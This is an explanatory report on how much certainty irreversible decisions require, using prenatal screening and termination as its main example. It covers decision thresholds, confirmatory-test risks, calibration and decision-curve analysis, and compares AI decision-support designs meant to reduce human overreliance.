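None of these rules requires a patient's report to state the PPV calculated from her group's base rate. British advertising guidance comes closest to requiring disclosure to the patient herself, but a clinic is expected to give a PPV only if it quotes a detection rate, so it can comply by giving no figures.

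## How much certainty should an irreversible decision require?

A patient who knows that her result has a 24% chance of being right still has to decide whether that is enough to act on. The answer depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Decision theory expresses this as a formula for the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is the better choice.

Let p be the probability that the condition is present. Acting when it is absent costs H, for harm. Failing to act when it is present costs B, for the benefit missed. A correct decision costs nothing on this scale, even if its outcome is terrible, because H and B measure only how much worse a mistake is than the right decision in the same situation. The *expected loss* of an option is the cost of its mistake multiplied by the chance of making it:

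- Acting: (1 − p) × H
- Not acting: p × B

Acting has the smaller expected loss when (1 − p)H is less than pB, which rearranges to:

p > H / (H + B)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If acting wrongly is nine times as bad as failing to act, the threshold is 90%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), which makes it easier to see that only how bad one mistake is relative to the other matters.

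Doctors often reason this way without a formula. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that they may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the threshold into medicine in 1975, for cases where no further test is available. Their later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of testing, which splits the single threshold in two. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test and follow the result between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

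### Adding a confirmatory test

The simplest case is a perfect test whose physical risk, discomfort and wait add up to a loss of c. Someone who takes the test always makes the right decision afterwards, so their expected loss is c. The best option is the one with the smallest expected loss out of (1 − p)H, pB and c.

In the SMART study of 22q11.2 screening, 23.7% of high-risk results were correct. Suppose a woman with such a result would want to end an affected pregnancy and considers ending an unaffected one nine times as bad as continuing an affected one. Then H is 9 and B is 1.

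| Option | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| End the pregnancy now | 0.763 × 9 = 6.9 |
| Continue without testing | 0.237 × 1 = 0.24 |
| Have the confirmatory test | c |

Testing is the best option if c is below 0.24, and continuing the pregnancy without testing is best if c is higher. Ending the pregnancy immediately is the worst option, with nearly 30 times the expected loss of continuing.

More generally, testing is best when p lies between c/B and 1 − c/H. If c is 0.1, that range runs from 10% to 98.9%. Having a test available therefore raises the probability above which this woman should act immediately from 90% to 98.9%.

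Real tests make errors, which narrows the range. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for this case, ignoring the test's own cost:

- Lower threshold: (1 − specificity) × H / [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]
- Upper threshold: specificity × H / [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

With the same weights and a free test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, the range runs from 8.3% to 99.9%. Below 8.3%, even a positive result would leave the probability under 90%, so the woman still shouldn't act. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say a test is useful for choosing a treatment only if its result can move the probability across the treatment threshold. In their example, an exercise test leaves the probability of heart disease at 98% if it is abnormal and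 76% if it is normal. A doctor whose threshold is 50% would treat the patient after either result.

### How risky is the confirmatory procedure?

The most serious part of c is the chance that the procedure causes a miscarriage. In 2014, British doctors commonly quoted 1% for amniocentesis and 1.5% for chorionic villus sampling (CVS). Ogilvie and Akolekar (2014), in *Pregnancy Loss Following Amniocentesis or CVS Sampling*, argued these figures were outdated. The 1% came from the only trial that had compared mid-pregnancy amniocentesis with no procedure, according to *New approach for estimating risk of miscarriage after chorionic villus sampling*, and doctors assumed CVS carried about the same risk.

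Current estimates are lower. The NHS's *Amniocentesis*, a page for British patients, gives a miscarriage risk of 1 in 200 and an infection risk below 1 in 1,000. Public Health Wales' *Information about antenatal screening tests* puts the added miscarriage risk from CVS below 0.5%, or about 1% with twins. *An overview of current prenatal genetic screening and diagnosis guidelines* (Santoli, Dotters-Katz and colleagues, 2025) reports a miscarriage risk of 0.13% to 0.27% for amniocentesis and 0.22% for CVS. The 0.11% that the Guangxi hospital cited is at the low end.

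The exact risk is hard to establish because women who have the procedure differ from those who don't. A large randomized trial would solve this, but *Foetal loss after chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis in twin pregnancies* considers one unlikely to be feasible or acceptable to patients. Two recent comparisons without randomization point in opposite directions:

- Bayraktar, Golbasi and colleagues (2026), in *The Association Between Amniocentesis and Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes*, found miscarriages in 0.68% of women who had amniocentesis and 0.27% of women who had NIPT. All of them had normal results.
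- In *Early Amniocentesis Versus Transabdominal Chorionic Villus Sampling for Early Invasive Prenatal Diagnosis*, the rate was 0.18% after CVS through the abdomen and 0.40% in a group without an invasive procedure.

CVS doesn't prevent miscarriages, so the lower rate after it must come from chance (there were only three miscarriages) or from differences between the groups. The Turkish study by Bayraktar and colleagues probably has a similar problem, but one that makes amniocentesis look more harmful than it is. Babies in that study were eight times as likely to have a low birth weight after amniocentesis, a larger increase than the needle could plausibly cause. The researchers adjusted only for the mother's age and earlier births.

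If a miscarriage caused by the procedure is as bad as ending an unaffected pregnancy, a miscarriage risk of r adds at most r × H to the burden of testing in the formula. At the NHS figure of 0.5%, this is 0.045 for the woman in the example, far below 0.24. The risk would have to exceed 2.6% before she would do better to continue without testing, if the test imposed no other burden.

The estimate of miscarriage risk matters more to someone with a higher threshold. Suppose another woman considers ending an unaffected pregnancy 99 times as bad as continuing an affected one. A miscarriage risk of 0.5% adds 0.50 to the expected harm of testing, which is more than the 0.24 expected from continuing the pregnancy without a test. A risk of 0.2% adds only 0.20, so testing is better. Ogilvie and Akolekar warn that exaggerating the risk may deter women from testing. If the true risk were 0.2%, an estimate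 of 0.5% would make testing wrongly appear to be the worse choice for this woman.

The upper end of the testing range is the same for both women. If miscarriage is the only harm from the test, c = rH, so 1 − c/H = 1 − r, or 99.5% using the NHS figure for r. Acting without confirmation is then justified only if the screening result is less likely to be wrong than the procedure is to cause a miscarriage.

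### Whose losses count?

The weights of 9 and 1 are illustrative. Nobody can calculate them from medical data, because they depend on what the person deciding cares about. A woman who considers it four times as bad to continue an affected pregnancy as to end an unaffected one has a threshold of 20%. At 23.7%, her expected loss is 0.76 if she ends the pregnancy and 0.95 if she continues without a test, so ending it would be consistent with her values if she couldn't get a test. If she could, she would do better to have any test whose expected loss to her is less than 0.76.

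Djulbegovic and colleagues explicitly include the patient's values when they calculate how probable a disease must be to justify a treatment that can harm anyone who takes it. The standard threshold is the chance that the treatment causes harm divided by the amount by which it lowers a sick patient's risk of the outcome it is meant to prevent. Their version multiplies this by how bad the patient considers the harm relative to that outcome. Suppose a drug harms 2% of patients and lowers the risk of a stroke from 20% to 10% in people who have the disease. Someone who thinks the harm is as bad as a stroke should take the drug if the probability of disease is above 20%, while someone who thinks it is twice as bad should take it only if the probability is above 40%.

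Patients who would never end the pregnancy and want information only to prepare face a different decision. For example, planning the birth at a hospital that can operate on newborns' hearts is inconvenient if the baby is healthy, but may save the life of a baby with a heart defect. If missing that opportunity is 20 times as bad as the needless inconvenience, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A 23.7% chance is then enough to start planning, even if it is far too low to justify ending a pregnancy. A blood test after the birth can confirm the diagnosis without risk to the pregnancy.

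### The value of waiting for information

The 1980 model treats testing as one more option in a single decision. Economists reached a similar conclusion by studying decisions over time. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural land whose future value is uncertain. The decision-maker can postpone development until next year but can't undo it. If next year will bring better information, developing now has an added disadvantage, because it removes the chance to use that information. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year and called this the "irreversibility effect".

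The extra value of waiting is called *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Even someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome should take it into account.

Suppose a patient has a 95% chance of having a disease, and a conclusive test result will arrive in two weeks. Waiting causes a harm of 0.1, whether or not the patient has the disease. One possible treatment is an operation that can't be undone, with H = 9 and B = 1 as before. The other is a drug that the patient can stop taking, so needless treatment causes only two weeks of side effects, a harm of 0.5.

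| Choice today | Expected loss with the operation | Expected loss with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Treat now | 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 |
| Wait, then follow the result | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Never treat | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At a 95% probability of disease, the patient is above the 90% threshold for the operation, so operating now is better than never operating, but waiting for the result is better still. With the drug, the patient should start at once and stop if the result is negative. The probability of disease and the coming result are the same in both cases, so the difference in timing comes from whether the patient can reverse the treatment.

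Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways. The first is the value of the result to a patient who has already waited. Without the result, the best choice would be to operate late, with an expected loss of 0.55. The result reduces that loss to 0.10, so it is worth 0.45. The second measure also subtracts the 0.10 loss caused by the delay, which makes waiting 0.35 better than operating today. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) shows how the two measures are related. The first is quasi-option value, the value of learning if one preserves the option. The second is a later concept from investment theory and measures the net value of preserving the option.

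Waiting for information has no option value if the information can't change the decision. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) showed that for all-or-nothing choices, option value cannot exceed the value of the information. A patient gains nothing by waiting for a result if they would refuse the operation regardless.

### When waiting is also irreversible

The argument for waiting holds only if the option will still be available when the information arrives. In pregnancy it may not be, because of legal time limits on abortion. According to the NHS, amniocentesis results for the three common trisomies take about three working days, but results for other conditions may take around two weeks, which can be too late where the limit is early. Delaying the procedure also carries a medical risk, because amniocentesis late in pregnancy may cause premature labour, according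 to the Genomics Education Programme, which trains British health staff.

The effect of a deadline depends on how close p is to the threshold. Suppose a woman with H = 9 and B = 1 has a result that is 95% likely to be right, and waiting for confirmation again adds a loss of 0.1. Ending the pregnancy now has an expected loss of 0.45. If there is a chance q that she will miss the deadline, waiting has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.95q. Waiting is better than acting now only if q is below about 37%.

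At a probability of 23.7%, the deadline doesn't change whether she should end the pregnancy now. Even if she were certain to miss it, the expected loss would be 0.24 from continuing and 6.9 from ending the pregnancy. A deadline can remove the option of testing first, but it doesn't lower the 90% threshold that applies without a test. A weak result is a reason not to act, though patients under time pressure may feel that they have to act on whatever they know.

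### What a confirmed diagnosis leaves uncertain

Even a perfect chromosome test would not show how a condition will affect the child. The effects of the 22q11.2 deletion, for example, vary widely, and Santoli and colleagues note that people with unusual numbers of sex chromosomes may have only mild features. The tests can also be inconclusive. Between 1% and 3% of microarrays, which look for small missing or extra pieces of DNA, find a change whose meaning nobody yet knows. About 1% of CVS results show mosaicism, and doctors then need amniocentesis to check whether it affects the fetus.

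Severity therefore needs its own threshold. Suppose a woman would want to end a severely affected pregnancy but continue a mildly affected one. She rates ending a mildly affected pregnancy as a loss of 6 and continuing a severely affected one as a loss of 4. By the same formula, ending the pregnancy is the better choice for her only if the chance of a severe form is above 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%. If half of children with the condition have the severe form, continuing is the better choice for her even if the diagnosis is certain.

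Djulbegovic and colleagues make a similar change to the model for patients who have already had a blood clot. The diagnosis is certain, but nobody knows who will have another clot. Doctors should therefore compare the risk of a new clot, not the probability of disease, with the risk of bleeding from blood thinners. Similarly, in prenatal screening, if someone's decision depends mainly on severity, a confirmatory test is worth less to them than the perfect test in the formula.

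### Must all losses fit on one scale?

The formula requires a person to say how many times worse one mistake is than the other, which many people can't or won't do. Someone who believes that ending a pregnancy is always wrong has no threshold. Nor does a parent who wouldn't consider the birth of a child with Down syndrome a loss, because B is then zero and no probability could justify acting. Others may think both mistakes are terrible in ways that no ratio can capture. Djulbegovic and colleagues also note that people often violate expected utility theory, on which the model rests, and that later models take account of regret. These violations show that the formula describes people's choices poorly, but they don't settle whether people should follow it.

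The case for confirming a result before ending a pregnancy doesn't depend on how losing an unaffected pregnancy compares with raising a disabled child. If 100 women end their pregnancies on SMART's high-risk result alone, about 76 of those pregnancies will be unaffected. If all 100 have amniocentesis first, the procedure will end fewer than one of those 76 on average, at the NHS risk figure. Both figures count losses of unaffected pregnancies, so they can be compared directly. The other drawbacks of testing are the wait and, if the diagnosis is confirmed, a later termination. A woman would have to consider these extremely serious to prefer acting without confirmation.

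### Harm from doing nothing

A strict precautionary rule would forbid any irreversible act until its basis is certain. This sets the formula's threshold at 100%, which treats the harm of inaction as negligible. Since medical tests are never quite certain, the rule would forbid nearly every operation. It would also forbid amniocentesis, because of the risk of miscarriage.

Waiting for more certainty can do harm, as it can with tuberculosis (TB). Untreated TB is often fatal, while the drugs are usually much less dangerous. Based on these risks, researchers have calculated that doctors should treat when the probability of TB is only 2% to 3%, according to the review by de Rooij and colleagues. When asked directly, most doctors wanted a probability of at least 20% to 50%.

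One explanation is that doctors consider causing a death worse than failing to prevent one. In a Rwandan study that the review describes, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. A doctor may reasonably believe that causing harm is morally worse than allowing it. But the patient dies in either case, so a doctor who applies this belief should say so rather than present the higher threshold as a medical fact.

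In another study in the review, Tom Boyles and colleagues asked doctors about imaginary patients with HIV and possible TB. The researchers worked out the doctors' thresholds from their choices, then calculated when a rapid TB test would be useful.

| Patient | Treat above this probability if no test is available | Range in which testing is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, in hospital | 79.6% | 8.2% to 97% |
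| Unstable, in hospital | 3.4% | 0.08% to 23% |
| Stable, outpatient | 74.5% | 6.2% to 96% |
| Unstable, outpatient | 29.1% | 0.92% to 77% |

The doctors wanted strong evidence before treating a stable patient, because delay was fairly safe, but they would treat an unstable patient in hospital at a probability of 3.4%. Requiring strong evidence for every patient would be harmless for some of them and deadly for others.

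Precaution is easier to defend as a rule that an irreversible step should wait while an affordable test could still change the decision. This rule follows from option value and doesn't require certainty. It also allows immediate action when waiting would do more harm than the test could prevent.

### Which errors in a probability matter?

An error in a stated probability does harm only if it changes what someone does. For a person with a threshold of 90% and no test available, the extra expected loss from a wrong decision is (H + B) multiplied by the distance between the true probability and the threshold. With H = 9 and B = 1:

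| Stated probability | True probability | Effect on the decision | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | None: the person doesn't act | 0 |
| 92% | 88% | The person acts but shouldn't | 0.2 |
| 99% | 24% | The person acts but shouldn't | 6.6 |

Small errors therefore matter only near the threshold, where they can change the decision. The most harmful errors put a probability on the wrong side of the threshold when its true value is far from it, as can happen when a patient reads a detection rate of 99% as the chance that her result is right. An average such as the expected calibration error doesn't account for the threshold, so the harmless 36-point error in the top row counts nine times as much as the 4-point error below it.

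The same miscalibration can change one person's decision and not another's. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the rest, when the true chances are 20% and 80%. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is above 50% makes the right choice every day. Someone with a threshold of 70% never takes one, and gets wet on most of the days forecast at 60%.

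If the probabilities are calibrated, people who use them have two guarantees, whatever their threshold. Their average loss will be what the stated probabilities imply, and no other way of using those probabilities would lower it. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls these guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets". *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) makes clear that the second covers only rules that depend on the prediction alone. A doctor who has also seen an ultrasound scan may do better than someone who follows only the prediction.

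Full calibration is hard to achieve when a system chooses among many diagnoses, because every combination of probabilities needs enough cases to check. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a more limited standard called *decision calibration*. It requires that for a chosen set of losses and decision rules:

average loss if outcomes followed the predictions = average loss with the real outcomes

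For a condition that is either present or absent, this means that among patients whose scores lead them to the same option (act, test or do nothing), the average stated probability must match the share who have the condition. A developer needs far less data to check this than to check every possible score. On images of skin lesions, the researchers' method led to better decisions than existing ways of recalibrating a model.

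Zhao and colleagues also show why an ordinary confidence score may not be enough for an irreversible decision. Calibrated confidence in a system's top answer is enough for someone who must either accept the answer or say "I don't know", and for whom all wrong answers are equally bad. A surgeon for whom removing a healthy organ is much worse than missing a harmless growth needs more than that score.

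*Decision-curve analysis*, a method from 2006, tests whether using a model does more good than harm at a given threshold. *Decision curve analysis* describes why it is needed: one model for prostate cancer separated cases better than another but was somewhat miscalibrated, and those two facts alone don't show which model a doctor should use. The method calculates a *net benefit*:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

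TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of people and t is the threshold. The last factor equals H/B, so the formula weights each false positive by its harm relative to the benefit of a true positive, then subtracts it. Taking no action for anyone gives a net benefit of zero.

SMART's high-risk results included 9 true positives and 29 false positives. The table shows net benefit multiplied by n for two ways of using these results. The 4.5% threshold for amniocentesis comes from the NHS miscarriage risk and the weights of 9 and 1.

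| Action after a high-risk result | Threshold | Net benefit across all 18,014 pregnancies |
|---|---|---|
| Have amniocentesis | 4.5% | 9 − 29 × 0.047 = 7.6 |
| End the pregnancy without confirmation | 90% | 9 − 29 × 9 = −252 |

With these weights, the screen is useful for choosing who should have amniocentesis, and better than offering amniocentesis to everyone, which would have a net benefit of −836. If women ended pregnancies on the screen's results alone, it would be much worse than no screening. The net benefit reaches zero when the threshold equals the PPV of 23.7%. The PPV's confidence interval of 11% to 40% is well above the 4.5% threshold and well below the 90% threshold, so its uncertainty doesn't affect either conclusion.

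A decision curve plots this calculation over a range of thresholds, so people with different values can find their own threshold. The range has to fit the decision. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, uses thresholds from 5% to 50%. A curve over that range could make a prenatal test look useful while leaving out the 90% threshold, where acting on the result alone does the most harm.

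## Which decision-support designs reduce harmful errors?

A well-calibrated probability helps only if it changes what the person who sees it does. Designers of decision support therefore also change what people see and when. They can show the probability, withhold doubtful answers, add warnings or pauses, list several possible answers, ask for the user's own judgment first, or require another test to confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

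Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare these designs, because following an AI when it is wrong (overreliance) may lead to an irreversible act, while rejecting it when it is right (underreliance) may cause only a delay.

### Showing a probability

The simplest design prints a probability next to each possible answer, so that people can think harder about doubtful ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026) tested this on visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. It divided 100 participants into five groups, and each person solved ten puzzles. One group worked alone. The other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a language model's explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the picture that influenced it, or the AI's probability for each option. The researchers chose six puzzles that the AI got right and four that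 it got wrong.

| | AI answer with probabilities | AI answer with language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that users followed | 75.8% | 84.2% |
| Wrong predictions that users recovered from | 37.5% | 16.2% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 60.5% | about 57% |

"Recovered" means that the user rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. Each group had 20 people who each saw four wrong predictions, so the percentages correspond to about 30 and 13 recoveries out of 80. Neither accuracy nor recovery differed significantly between the kinds of support, though recovery came close (p = 0.055). The groups also used different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while a specialized puzzle-solving network supplied the probabilities, and the network's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

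If the difference in recovery is real, the two designs can cause different amounts of harm despite their similar accuracy. Out of 100 predictions like these, users who saw probabilities would leave 25 wrong ones uncorrected and pass up 15 right ones, compared with 34 and 9 for users who saw explanations. If each right prediction passed up counts as 1 unit of harm and each wrong one left uncorrected counts as 9, the total harm is 240 with probabilities and 315 with explanations.

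The same researchers got the opposite result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, explanations and probabilities. People who read its explanations were right 72.5% of the time and recovered from 47.5% of its errors. People who saw its probabilities were right 47.0% of the time, about the same as people who saw only its answers, and recovered from 35.0% of its errors. A reader can check a written argument against the wording of a logic question. Checking a description of a visual pattern is probably harder. A screening result is more like the visual puzzle, because a patient can't check the laboratory's count of DNA fragments by reading an explanation of it.

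More detailed displays have not solved the problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered eight medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. A single score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers without making them agree with the model more. Neither this score nor the finer markings reliably improved accuracy. This may be partly because the study used the model's ordinary scores, which can be overconfident even when the answer is wrong.

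People can also like a display that doesn't help them. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred and trusted answers that used colour to show how likely each phrase was to be factual. They also found these answers easier to check. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), by contrast, highlighting uncertain text worsened people's opinion of the system and, of the three designs tested, had the least effect on whether they relied on it.

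### Abstention

*Abstention* means that the system withholds an answer when it is too uncertain, and the person decides without it. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, describe a version for yes-or-no predictions that measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability. Entropy is 0 when p is 0% or 100% and highest, at 1, when p is 50%. If the developer sets the cutoff at 0.7, the system withholds every prediction between about 19% and 81%.

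That range suits someone whose decision threshold is near 50%. A woman who would end a pregnancy only above 90% needs the most care with results close to 90%. A result of 88% has an entropy of 0.53, so the system would show it as reasonably certain, although it is below her threshold. For an irreversible decision, it makes more sense to withhold or flag results near the threshold at which someone would act, which differs between people.

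Abstention also helps only if people do better alone on the withheld cases than they would with a doubtful prediction. The April 2026 comparison recalculated its puzzle results under a related rule that automatically accepted the AI's answer when its top option was much more probable than its second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of the AI's errors that were corrected fell from 37.5% to 31.2%. This result doesn't show how people would do if the system withheld its answer, because these participants had always seen it.

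Laboratories abstain when they report that a prenatal blood test gave no result, which happened in 1.5% of pregnancies in SMART, the study of 22q11.2 screening. A common cause is a low fetal fraction, which is more frequent in heavier women and in pregnancies with trisomy 18 or 13. A missing result can therefore be a weak sign of a problem. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advises doctors to offer these patients counselling, a detailed ultrasound scan and a diagnostic test. An AI system that abstains needs a similar follow-up plan, or users may take the missing answer as reassurance.

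Some groups get fewer answers than others. Heavier women more often have to choose between another blood sample and an invasive procedure. Sargeant and colleagues describe the same problem in lending, where predictions tend to be less certain for applicants from groups with little past data. If the model abstained when uncertain, more of these applicants would go to a slower review that depends on the individual loan officer. The paper argues that this could be unlawful indirect discrimination in the UK unless the lender can justify it.

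### Extra friction on uncertain cases

*Selective friction* shows every prediction but slows acceptance of doubtful ones, for example with a warning, an extra click or a pause. Sargeant and colleagues consider a yellow warning flag legally safer than abstention, because everyone still gets a decision made with the AI's help. They are unsure whether it improves decisions. A loan officer who sees a flag on a favourable prediction may refuse the loan. In research they cite, most lenders' overrides of an algorithm were no better than chance or favoured groups that already had an advantage.

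American courts have used a similar design. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, but required each report to include five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have few ways to evaluate the program and tend to stay close to a score once they have seen it.

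*Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Radensky, Burson and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test in which 33 radiologists looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Alerts that marked unusually high or low AI confidence did not improve their accuracy. The radiologists had little room to improve, since they had already judged about seven in eight of the relevant X-rays correctly before seeing the AI's suggestion. In earlier interviews, one physician called a different alert, for images unlike the training data, "more of a nuisance than anything".

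A warning that an AI may be wrong is a test for a rare event, so false positives can outnumber true ones. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and a flag appears on 15 of those errors and on 185 correct answers. The flag has a sensitivity of 75%, but only 15 of the 200 flags (7.5%) mark an actual error. Users who learn this will probably start clicking through the warnings, which is called *alarm fatigue*. The other five errors, which the AI made with high confidence, get no flag.

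Designers can limit the burden of friction by adding it only when someone might take an irreversible step. In the SMART study, a pause before acting on a high-risk result would have affected 38 of 18,014 pregnancies. The pause would have applied however certain the software was, including when it was confident and wrong.

### Adjusting support to the user's trust

Friction can also depend on the user instead of the case. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing imaginary patients. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

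Doctors whose trust was high accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers then tried several kinds of support:

| Support | When it appeared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons the AI might be right | Trust below 5 | Less underreliance |
| Reasons the AI might be wrong | Trust above 8 | Less overreliance |
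| A 10-second pause after the AI's answer | Trust above 8 | Less overreliance |
| A 10-second "AI is thinking" message before the answer | Trust below 5 | No clear benefit |

Showing people reasons the AI might be wrong when their trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. Showing these reasons every time helped less. Lay people working with an overconfident AI did worse at high-trust moments if they always saw such reasons than if they never did. Only lay participants saw the pause and the "thinking" message. The pause may have worked better because participants already had an answer to examine while they waited.

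*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found that selectively adding information works better than always adding it. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, and GPT-4 wrote arguments for the AI's prediction based on each fact about the person. Showing all the arguments didn't improve accuracy. The researchers then used an algorithm to predict, from earlier participants' behaviour, how each argument would affect a decision, and showed only those most likely to lead to a correct decision. This improved accuracy and reduced overreliance on the AI.

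Both methods need repeated decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate trust accurately from people's behaviour, so they had to ask participants about their trust after every problem, when they had just learned whether the AI was right. A doctor who reads hundreds of AI reports might provide enough information to estimate trust, but a patient usually gets one screening result, which leaves no record of trust for the methods to use.

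### Sets of possible answers

A system can list every answer that it can't rule out, such as "influenza or pneumonia", instead of giving only one. *Conformal prediction* makes such lists so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, called the *coverage*. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version that scores each possible answer as 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for it.

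Suppose a clinic wants 90% coverage and has 19 past patients whose diagnoses it knows.

1. For each past patient, it calculates the score of the true diagnosis. A high score means the model had given the truth a low probability.
2. It sorts the 19 scores and takes the 18th lowest, which in this example is 0.85.
3. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

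| | Influenza | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 92% | 6% | 2% | Influenza |
| Patient B | 55% | 35% | 10% | Influenza, pneumonia |
| Patient C | 50% | 32% | 18% | All three |

The 90% comes from the ranking. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 19 past ones, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce longer lists. Noorani and colleagues cite an experiment by Varun Babbar and colleagues in which advice in the form of lists made people more accurate.

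For a rare condition, however, the guarantee can be almost worthless. In SMART, a system that listed only "no deletion" for every pregnancy would have had 99.9% coverage and missed every case. The laboratory could avoid this by using data from affected pregnancies to set a separate cutoff, but guaranteeing 99% coverage among those pregnancies would take at least 99 known cases, and SMART had 12. At SMART's base rate of about 1 in 1,500, finding 99 cases would mean testing about 150,000 pregnancies.

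Even then, the patient would not learn how likely her result is to be right, because coverage among affected pregnancies is similar to sensitivity, not to PPV. A list such as "deletion or no deletion" is harder to mistake for a diagnosis than "deletion detected", but it doesn't show that no deletion is three times as likely as a deletion.

Coverage can also fall when new patients differ from the old ones, as after a prevalence shift. Noorani and colleagues add that doctors may change how they work once they know what the system is good at, which can also break the coverage guarantee.

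The paper's own method starts with the doctor's list of possible diagnoses. The system then adds likely diagnoses and removes unlikely ones, with separate limits on how often it may remove a right answer and how often it may fail to add a missing one. Suppose the doctor's list contains the right diagnosis 80% of the time. If the system wrongly removes it in at most 5% of those cases and adds it in at least 70% of the others, the final list contains it at least 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 90% of the time. In tests on images, medical text and numerical predictions, the combined lists contained the right answer more often than the human's or the AI's alone, or were shorter, or both.

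### Asking for the user's judgment first

People who see an AI's answer before thinking about a case may look only for reasons to agree with it. A system can prevent this by asking for their answer first. This technique is a *cognitive forcing function*, which *Engaging with AI* (2025) describes as an interruption that moves people from intuitive to deliberate thinking when they make a decision.

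The best-known early test is a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues with 199 people. It compared ordinary AI explanations with three other designs: asking people to decide before seeing the AI's answer, making them wait for the answer, and showing it only on request. These designs reduced overreliance compared with the explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

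Later studies are less favourable. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested three ways of reducing reliance on a language model, including one that withheld the direct answer so that people had to work it out. People relied more on themselves but took significantly longer. In general, the designs reduced useful reliance as well as overreliance. Participants' confidence also rose more when they had chosen wrongly whether to rely on the model. Only a disclaimer about relying on the model improved people's choices about when to follow it, and only on LSAT questions.

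Committing to an answer can make people too attached to it. In another part of the April 2026 study, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. Yet overall, participants' own answers were right only 37% of the time before they saw the AI's. Having people answer first also doesn't eliminate overreliance on the AI. All the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study gave their own diagnosis first, and they still accepted a quarter of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high.

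In prenatal care, judging first could mean recording the chance of a condition before the blood test, based on the woman's age, her family history and any scan. The doctor would then have the starting odds for Bayes' rule. The woman could also say in advance, when she isn't frightened by a positive result, what she would want to know before making a decision. But a patient has no informed first diagnosis of her own to compare with the laboratory's.

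### Requiring a confirmatory test

The designs above mostly rearrange existing information, while a required confirmatory test adds new evidence. A positive result from the AI or the blood screen leads only to that test, and the irreversible step has to wait for the test's result.

Of SMART's 38 high-risk results, 9 were correct. Suppose all 38 women have a second test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and its errors are unrelated to those of the screen. On average, 8.9 of the 9 affected pregnancies and 0.3 of the 29 unaffected ones would test positive again. The chance that a positive result is correct would rise from 24% to 97%. A warning or a pause can't make a positive result more likely to be correct, but it may persuade someone to have the second test.

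No trial seems to have compared requiring a confirmatory test with only recommending one. The evidence comes from women who had the test, such as those in Shaoxing who continued the pregnancy after learning that their positive screening result was false. Some of them would probably have ended their pregnancies without the test, since most of the women there who had no confirmation ended theirs.

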